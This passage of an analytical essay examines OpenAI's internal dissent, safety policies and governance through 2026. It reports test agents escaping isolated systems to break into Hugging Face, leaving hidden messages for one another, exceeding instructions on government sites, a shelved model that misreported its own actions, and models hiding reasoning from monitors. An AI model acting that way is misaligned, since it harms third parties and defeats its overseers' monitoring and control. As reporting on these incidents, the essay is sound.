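| Paperwork | A scorecard of risks | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards for an internal advisory group | Tighter |

OpenAI said it wanted to concentrate on severe risks that it could measure. That is a reasonable aim, since a long list of vague risks can create a lot of paperwork without providing much protection. It left persuasion out of the framework but planned to handle it through its other policies.

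The exception for rivals is harder to defend. OpenAI attached conditions to it, such as announcing the change publicly and keeping its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. But Steven Adler had warned three months earlier that labs would feel pressure to speed up if others cut corners, and the exception gave OpenAI a way to respond to that pressure. Adler also pointed out that OpenAI's list of changes omitted the reduced testing of specially trained versions.

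The 2024 resignations did not prevent OpenAI from loosening its safety rules a year later. They may have encouraged the company to improve its safety documentation, but several other labs were writing similar policies at the time, and no public evidence connects the new reports with anyone who left.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised another revision that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The reasons it gave were a security breach involving its own agents and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of capability in cyberattacks.

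Around the same time, OpenAI's *pacing our model development* called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require companies to monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and testing. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Kokotajlo told Goldman that this opposition was "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022", when labs had hoped to turn voluntary commitments into a template for legislation. The new position is closer to that plan. It also suits OpenAI commercially, because the company had just started paying for this kind of monitoring and a law would make its competitors pay for it too.

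### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do, and was relying on isolated test systems to contain them. The models escaped those systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find answers to the test.

Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that should have been working separately had found a way to leave messages for one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and some tried increasingly risky ways to finish it. A few recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part.

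The warning signs had begun two months earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an internal service fails, then resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
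| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, which reconstructed more than 17,000 of their actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI first attributed the breach to a combination of models that included "an even more capable pre-release model". In August it said that a research model it had never intended to release had mainly caused it. Rules that apply only when a company launches a product would not have covered such a model.

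OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run it on the tests in question. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but somewhat overstates the software's ability, since OpenAI had improved its monitors with the breach in mind.

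It is unclear whether the people who resigned from OpenAI would have prevented the breach. Better monitoring and security were on Leike's list in 2024, and both failed here. However, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest but misjudged which work that was, and its staff still noticed the problem in May. Nothing published so far shows that any particular person who had left would have caught it sooner.

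### Two pauses and a cancelled release

After the breach, OpenAI stopped some of its models from running code or using the internet in its research systems, then restored access project by project. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI described the pause on 18 August.

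Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to the escaped model. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cautioned that the pause was not a development freeze and called OpenAI's term "pacing" deliberately fuzzy. That assessment is fair, because OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

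That month Altman told employees he was open to slowing down if rival labs would do the same. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) placed Altman's remarks in the context of security incidents, employee resignations and warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. One could argue that OpenAI would therefore give up less by slowing down, but the shortage would not explain why it added monitors that use more computing power.

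On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. In one case, they found already public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere. Hours after the disclosure, the company began its second pause, stopping training of its latest models, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Condon (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that both pauses followed incidents involving OpenAI's agents, and the company expected to need more pauses.

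Three days later OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its tests had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a delay, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release the model.

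OpenAI's decision in 2026 to give up a flagship release because of how the model behaved is the strongest evidence that its approach to releases had changed. In 2024, according to Meyer, staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. The 2026 announcement was well timed, coming a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, but that does not make the test results less serious.

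### Incidents or resignations?

The incidents explain these decisions much better than the resignations do. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities as its reasons for slowing down in August. The second pause came within hours of another disclosure, and the model OpenAI held back in September had failed its tests. These explanations are awkward for the company because each involves admitting that it could not fully control its own models.

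The dates of the resignations fit poorly with the idea that they led to the two pauses or the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Leike and Kokotajlo had left more than two years before the first pause. Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned in early 2026 over advertising and the Pentagon agreement, issues that had little to do with containing AI agents. David Robinson's essay appeared on 3 October, according to The News International, and all three decisions came before it. He may have objected inside the company earlier, but no public account shows that he influenced any of the decisions.

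Siddiqui's mention of resignations is the best evidence that the departures had an effect, but it describes the mood that September and does not link any decision to a person who left. One of the researchers who quit that month, Jacob Coxon, left Anthropic rather than OpenAI. The head of Anthropic had also called for a slowdown, which suggests that the pressure for caution did not come only from OpenAI's former staff.

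The people who left may have had a slower influence. By 2026 they had spent two years telling the press and legislators that OpenAI was moving too fast, so a serious incident was more likely to look like proof of a known problem than like a freak accident. This is plausible but hard to test, because an AI company whose agents had just broken into another business and tampered with its systems would have faced intense pressure even if nobody had resigned in protest.

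Beaumont reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. They could do so because they still worked there and could examine the model before its release.

### Pachocki's proposal for industry limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to how capable their models may become. They would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. Further limits could follow. *Polish scientist at OpenAI proposes limit to development of AI* (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026) reported that Altman backed the idea and that Pachocki warned AI might begin to speed up its own development as early as 2027.

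Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explained that the limit would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower perplexity is better, and a score of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

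OpenAI measures its models' loss on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely options if the loss uses the usual natural logarithm. Models began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 2.1 options, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki expects the next major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or about 2 options. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote. He did not say exactly where the first limit should be.

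This measure is attractive because no one has to guess which dangerous ability will come next. Perplexity has tended to fall as models become more capable in general, whereas a test of hacking skill measures only hacking.

Comparing companies is difficult, however. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that Anthropic's models split the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 76. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.76 per token, while one that divides it into 125 has an average of 0.61 and appears to have passed a limit that the first has not reached. The companies could fix this by measuring the loss per character, but they would still need to test their models on the same text.

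Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, raised that second problem on 4 December. He pointed out that each lab uses its own private code, so their scores are not comparable. He also argued that the limit would cover only the first stage of training, and that labs might respond by doing more reinforcement learning afterwards, which "may be a more dangerous path". Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, both had a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Pachocki's proposal could survive this objection because he had allowed for "other measurements" besides perplexity, but it would have to rely heavily on them.

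Robinson was at most a possible influence on Pachocki. Robinson had asked for slow, careful planning seven weeks before Pachocki published, and an agreed stopping point is a step in that direction. But Altman had been discussing a joint slowdown since September, and Pachocki based his case on what he expected from the next models and on the declining reliability of current monitoring.

The proposal is also voluntary. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that September's pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", which helps explain why the company wants its rivals to accept the same limits. Neither their essay nor Pachocki's provided for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan suggested placing independent evaluators inside the labs, which is closer to the independent testing that William Saunders asked the US Senate for in 2024.

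## What employees changed by staying

Employees can also change OpenAI without leaving it. Their greatest success came in November 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to resign and the board reinstated Sam Altman. Employees who stayed have since won smaller concessions, including in a 2026 dispute over political donations. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, and their colleagues now have to guess how much dissent the company will accept.

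### The letter that brought Altman back

The staff letter became public on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the board removed Altman. The signatories told the directors they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Greg Brockman unless the board reinstated both men and every director resigned. About 500 people had signed by that morning, and the total eventually reached at least 702 of roughly 770 employees, or 91%. The board agreed to reinstate Altman late on Tuesday.

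The staff got most of what they had demanded. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs, though not at first to the board, and Adam D'Angelo stayed on as a director.

Some employees signed for reasons other than confidence in Altman. Mira Murati was the first to sign, although she had complained to the board about his management, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who had told Altman on a video call that he was fired, signed too, hoping to save the company. Many employees also had money at stake, because Altman's removal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

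### Why a mass threat is stronger than one resignation

When one researcher quits, colleagues can take over her work, but OpenAI could not have kept operating with a tenth of its staff while Microsoft employed most of the people who knew how its models worked. The board could not tell how many signatories were serious, but even if only a third were, 234 people would have left at once.

As in Gehlbach's model, the threat also left room to bargain, because the board could still keep its workforce by meeting the demands. Brockman and the three researchers who had already quit came back only because everyone else's threat succeeded.

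Signing the letter was much safer than resigning alone. OpenAI could hardly punish 702 people, and Microsoft had assured the signers that it had jobs for all of them. Daniel Kokotajlo had no such protection when he refused to sign his exit papers five months later. His refusal is therefore better evidence of conviction than any one signature on the letter, though the letter had far more effect.

Staff pressure does not always favour caution, either. The 2023 letter, in which a majority of staff used what Hirschman called voice, helped to remove the safety-minded directors. Their loss all but settled the decision to leave for Kokotajlo, a dissenter.

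### Brockman and Leading the Future

In 2026, some employees turned against Leading the Future, a super PAC that Brockman was funding. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with plans to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI. It has campaigned against candidates who want stricter regulation, including Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety.

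According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), the super PAC said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Election records cited by Gizmodo show that each of them gave $12.5 million in 2025, but the couple never gave the second half.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Leading the Future says the second $25 million will arrive by the end of March |
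| End of March | The money has not arrived |
| May | Employees press OpenAI's global affairs chief about the super PAC |
| 1 June | OpenAI publishes a statement distancing itself from the group |
| About 11 June | Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more |
| July | News breaks that employees are funding a rival super PAC |
| September | About 100 Democratic campaign workers urge their party to refuse the group's money |
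| 30 September | The New York Times reports Brockman's decision |

In Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, an employee said the May meeting was tense. Staff wanted Chris Lehane, the global affairs chief, to clarify the company's connection to the super PAC. OpenAI had already told reporters that month that it had no corporate affiliation with the group, as Obsolete noted, but it had not said so publicly in its own name.

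OpenAI did so in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views," it wrote. It also criticised astroturfing, in which a paid campaign poses as a popular movement. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages to report that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for employees that day.

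Some staff were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that the post was useful because employees could now show it to congressional staff.

Transformer doubted that the separation was as complete as OpenAI claimed. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. Nathan Leamer, who ran an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI, had said in May that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's donation, but he apparently didn't see it as purely personal.

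About ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company". He regretted that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and said he had no plans to donate more "at this time".

### Staff pressure or public backlash?

In *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Yildirim (2026) attributed the reversal to an intense backlash. The public had soured on AI and data centres, and association with the super PAC had become a serious liability for candidates. The Guardrails Alliance, the rival that employees were funding, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

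The dates rule out some of these pressures. The Democratic campaign workers published their letter about three months after Brockman's Slack message, so the letter cannot have prompted it. The employees' donations to the rival also became public after the message, although Brockman may have known how those colleagues felt. The missed deadline in March weakens the opposite theory, because it came before the May meeting. Brockman may already have had doubts, or he may have just been late.

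The best evidence for staff pressure is that Brockman told employees about the decision in June but never announced it publicly. The public learned of it from the press more than three months later. An executive trying to placate voters would have had good reason to publicise it. Brockman also listed the effect on "people here" among his regrets.

Public criticism still mattered, since the group could hardly have reflected badly on OpenAI if nobody outside the company had objected to it. Brockman had also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Most likely, outside criticism embarrassed the staff, who then persuaded Brockman. The word "forced" in Lovely's headline is a little strong, since Brockman could reverse the decision at any time.

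Seven employees gave more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Brockman's unpaid $25 million was about 116 times as much. But Leading the Future kept his first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so it could continue without him.

Employees also say they changed OpenAI's position on regulation. In the spring, staff said they were disappointed that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent audits at the last minute, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026).

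A spokesperson told Curi that OpenAI has "a lot of debate", but that it bases its policies on what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. This explanation fits OpenAI's position on the California bill better than its position on the Illinois one, which changed before the Hugging Face breach. Curi also reported that AI companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. Staff pressure probably contributed to the Illinois decision, but the evidence is weaker than for Brockman's donation, where a message to staff mentions employees.

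### The dismissals of Wang, Korbak and Balesni

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development.

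OpenAI said Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking an article about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information and said they had stayed within the scope of their jobs when dealing with outsiders.

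The table sets out what each of them says, and which records might settle the matter.

| Person | Their account | Records that might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | He removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and kept his managers informed | The material he shared, and his managers' replies |
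| Wang | She accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes | Her requests to IT, and the email logs |

OpenAI answered on 9 October that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not say what the violations were. It also did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

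Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that its stated concern was the handling of information. Wang also accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen. The dispute is mostly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while Korbak and colleagues say that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was writing its internal policies "in real time". If they are right, the rule against what Korbak did may not have existed when he wrote to METR.

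OpenAI holds most of the records, and outsiders cannot decide the dispute without them. The company may have good reasons not to publish private correspondence or security details, so its silence doesn't prove that the accusations are weak. The three also have an obvious interest in appearing to have lost their jobs for doing them well.

Their public posts went further than their joint letter. In the letter, they worried that norms inside OpenAI were shifting and that employees no longer knew where they stood. Wang wrote on X that the message to colleagues was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, summarised their position as being that the company had punished them for being outspoken. The letter's milder claim is easier to defend because it does not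 depend on OpenAI's motive.

The three said the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak" and were "chilling" OpenAI's open culture. OpenAI said the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe, Curi reported. Its position implies that employees who follow the rules have nothing to fear. Some chilling effect seems likely even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, since nobody outside the investigation knows exactly what to avoid.

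The letter contains a remedy for that. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without disclosing anything about their own cases. They also asked it to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and asked AI companies to stop making changes that leave models harder to monitor.

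### Doubts about the strongest models

Less than eight weeks after the dismissals, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were again telling the press about their worries. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and reports that many staff no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest unreleased models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models.

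They gave two technical reasons. First, during reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at winning rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers have relied on models' written reasoning to catch this cheating, but Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, test results could look reassuring because the model had learned to write what its monitors wanted to read.

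Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face breach supports the point, since the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had never planned to release. Keeping a model internal would prevent customers from misusing it, but the model could still escape during testing.

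OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Executives and employees seem closer on safety in public. Altman had just called his chief scientist's proposal for industry limits the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

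Two dozen sources across two companies cannot show what share of OpenAI's staff has these doubts, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But the account shows that the October dismissals had not silenced everyone. The sources Mills quoted were anonymous, whereas Wolfe and Jain had commented on the super PAC under their own names. Mills's sources may have withheld their names out of fear, or because unreleased models are confidential and a political donation is not.

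### When staff pressure works

Some researchers have unusual leverage because they are scarce. Companies have offered the most sought-after ones hundreds of millions of dollars in pay, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. Programme managers such as Wang have less leverage because they are easier to replace than the scientists rivals want to hire.

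Large numbers can make up for this, but nothing since has drawn close to the same share of employees as the 2023 letter. In 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development. That was about 9% of roughly 4,500 employees, compared with 91% in 2023, though it is still a lot of people to sign something that might slow their own company down.

The successes of 2026 also required OpenAI to give up fairly little. It sacrificed nothing by making the statement on political groups, and Brockman saved $25 million of his own money. After staff and customers objected to the Pentagon agreement in March, the company amended the contract but kept it. SB 315 may place some burdens on OpenAI, but it will place them on rivals too.

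Withholding the strongest models would be far more expensive. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and customers would pay a great deal for that kind of ability. Staff can win an argument when a lot of money is at stake, as the researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra did, but those researchers could point to safety tests the model had failed. Employees who have only a forecast, or whose evidence comes from a model that may be deceiving its testers, will find it harder to persuade anyone.

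### How departures affect those who stay

OpenAI's staff have continued to object, although on the drain view resignations should make the remaining critics quieter. In the months after Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski resigned in early 2026, employees confronted Lehane and funded a rival to Brockman's super PAC. This doesn't show that the resignations emboldened them, because OpenAI had grown almost sixfold since 2023 and many of those who objected in 2026 may have been new.

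The clearest example of a resignation encouraging colleagues to speak up comes from Anthropic. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and attacked the company's safety practices, several employees publicly endorsed his concerns. He probably made this easier for them by raising the concerns publicly first. They may also have felt safe because Anthropic's chief executive was calling for caution. No similar episode at OpenAI is on record.

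Dismissals probably have the opposite effect. A colleague who resigns in protest has chosen to give up her job, and the people who stay can support her criticism without leaving. When OpenAI dismisses someone for reasons it won't explain, those who stay learn that they might lose their jobs without knowing which rule they broke. Korbak's case is the most discouraging for safety staff, since the contact with METR that he says led to his dismissal was part of the work OpenAI had assigned him.

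## The board, the attorneys general and the courts

OpenAI's nonprofit board, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and the courts can give the company orders. Former employees have appealed to both attorneys general and to a federal court, and one former researcher now sits on the board. The officials had usually started to act before former staff publicly appealed to them.

### How the Safety and Security Committee began

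OpenAI's board announced the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, 13 days after Jan Leike resigned. The directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman sat on it with five employees, including Leike's successor, John Schulman. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards and advise the full board. Altman was also chief executive, so he was helping to judge his own company's safety work.

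Leike's resignation and criticism may have influenced OpenAI's decision to form the committee. The dates fit, but no document or witness connects him with the decision. OpenAI had already promised new board committees in March, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal, and it announced this one together with the news that it had begun training its next major model. Leike may have hurried the decision, or turned a general plan for more committees into a plan for a safety committee.

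A bigger change came that September, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. It could now delay a release until OpenAI dealt with the committee's safety concerns. OpenAI said it made these changes on the committee's own advice. The committee's authority still rests on a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). By that September, Leike was one of many critics, since members of Congress had spent the summer asking about the company's safety record.

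### Whether the committee has stopped a release

The committee has delayed releases, but there is no public record of it cancelling one. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee's requests for more data had held up a model in many other cases, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its power.

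Without those details, it is hard to say how much the testimony proves. It would be accurate whether the delay was two days or two months, and the model's developers might have agreed to either. Kolter was describing his own committee's record, though he was under oath. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra that September, it cited failed safety tests and did not publicly credit the committee.

OpenAI had not been about to release the model mainly responsible for the July breach at Hugging Face. The committee formally oversees how OpenAI develops its models too, but it can only intervene if someone tells it about a problem. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Сизов reported that, by September, Kolter had made no public comment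 on that summer's incidents.

Not For Private Gain also doubted that the committee had enough help, since its members are part-time directors and the nonprofit has not announced any staff to support their oversight. At the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The campaign thought this ignored the nonprofit's duty to oversee safety. Taylor was answering a question about who does safety research, so he may have meant the remark more narrowly than it sounds, but it is still odd that the chair left out the nonprofit's power to stop a launch.

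### Paul Christiano's return

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. After leaving OpenAI in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model could threaten people.

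In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. The two figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he expects the annual risk to grow. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model.

He worried that AI systems might soon be able to do AI research without people, and that better systems would then build still better ones. He thought six months of this could produce more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He also worried that companies, by training AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, might teach the agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that recent incidents had shown this was "not just a theoretical possibility".

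Christiano did not think that OpenAI, or the industry, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI with similar fears about AGI. Christiano joined the board, where he has a vote, because he believed the company could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge all AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify.

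OpenAI's obligation to the attorneys general best explains why there was a seat for Christiano. The company had to add a second nonprofit-only director by late October 2026, and he joined seven weeks before that deadline. The two directors it added in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, did not meet the requirement because they joined both boards. Both also run companies that buy OpenAI's products. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) linked Christiano's arrival to the renewed scrutiny that followed the escapes of OpenAI's agents. That scrutiny may explain why the company wanted a safety researcher.

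Protest resignations played little visible part in it. Christiano had left without publicly criticising OpenAI, and he returned with formal power more than five years later. Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found something similar among American officials, who were much more likely to regain high office if they had left quietly.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024 the press reported that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, and the company published a version of the plan that December. The nonprofit would have received shares in the business and become a very rich charity with no authority over how OpenAI built AI. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, explained in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) that the existing structure made it harder to raise money and to pay employees in equity.

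| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | News of the plan breaks |
| 9 October 2024 | Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opens a review |
| December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its plan |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees file a court brief against it |
| 23 April 2025 | More than 30 experts, nine of them former employees, write to both attorneys general |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI says the nonprofit will keep control |
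| 5 September 2025 | The attorneys general warn OpenAI about safety after the deaths of young users |
| 27–28 October 2025 | California and Delaware agree not to object, on conditions |

The twelve former employees asked the federal court hearing Musk's case to consider their brief. They included Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Gretchen Krueger, Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell and Jacob Hilton. Drawing on their time at the company, they said OpenAI had cited its nonprofit control when recruiting and had repeatedly called it critical to the mission. In their account, Altman told a staff meeting in late 2020 that the nonprofit's oversight was paramount.

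OpenAI responded that the nonprofit would continue to exist. This did not answer the objection, because the nonprofit could have survived for decades without controlling anything.

The earlier fight over exit contracts probably helped make the brief possible, because under the old terms former employees could have lost their equity for signing it.

Goldman (2025) reported that the open letter's signatories urged the officials who could block the plan to intervene, arguing that the change would remove key safeguards and endanger OpenAI's founding mission. AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025) described the former employees' fear of what would happen if OpenAI built AI that outperforms people after leaving the charity's control.

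OpenAI dropped that part of the plan 12 days later, saying it had listened to civic leaders and held talks with both attorneys general. Later that month, OpenAI (2025) maintained in a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that its charitable mission had "remained its North Star" and that it had changed its structure to pursue that mission against profit-seeking competitors.

### What the attorneys general required

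An attorney general is a state's chief law officer and usually supervises its charities. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which under OpenAI's mission means all of humanity. Jennings and Bonta could therefore challenge the restructuring in a way that former employees could not.

Their most important condition is that directors of the business, OpenAI Group, may consider only the mission when making decisions about safety and security. For example, if postponing a model by a month would cost shareholders $500 million, the directors could weigh that loss in an ordinary business decision, but not when deciding whether the model is safe.

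Someone still has to decide whether a decision is commercial or a matter of safety and security. The sales team might see a launch date chosen to beat a rival as a commercial decision, while the people testing the model might think it reckless. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security".

The conditions also protect the Safety and Security Committee. It stays with the nonprofit, its chair may not join the Group's board, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Bartlett thought this gave the committee a "pretty active role". According to the memorandum, the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so the officials mostly preserved an existing power. This was still worthwhile because OpenAI must now notify California before materially changing that power.

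OpenAI also agreed to publish annual reports on its progress towards the mission and to meet regularly with the attorneys general. When Not For Private Gain checked the conditions in September 2026, it judged OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of them. It listed three as potentially violated: considering only the mission in safety decisions, giving the nonprofit enough resources, and keeping a majority of independent directors. Its main evidence on the safety condition was the Hugging Face breach. That accident was serious enough to justify asking what the directors considered, but it does not show that they put profits first.

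### How much the officials relied on former staff

Jennings opened her review six months before the brief and the letter, so former staff did not prompt it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the May reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. She says keeping the nonprofit in control was one of her aims from the start. She also hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal, so she did not need former employees to explain it.

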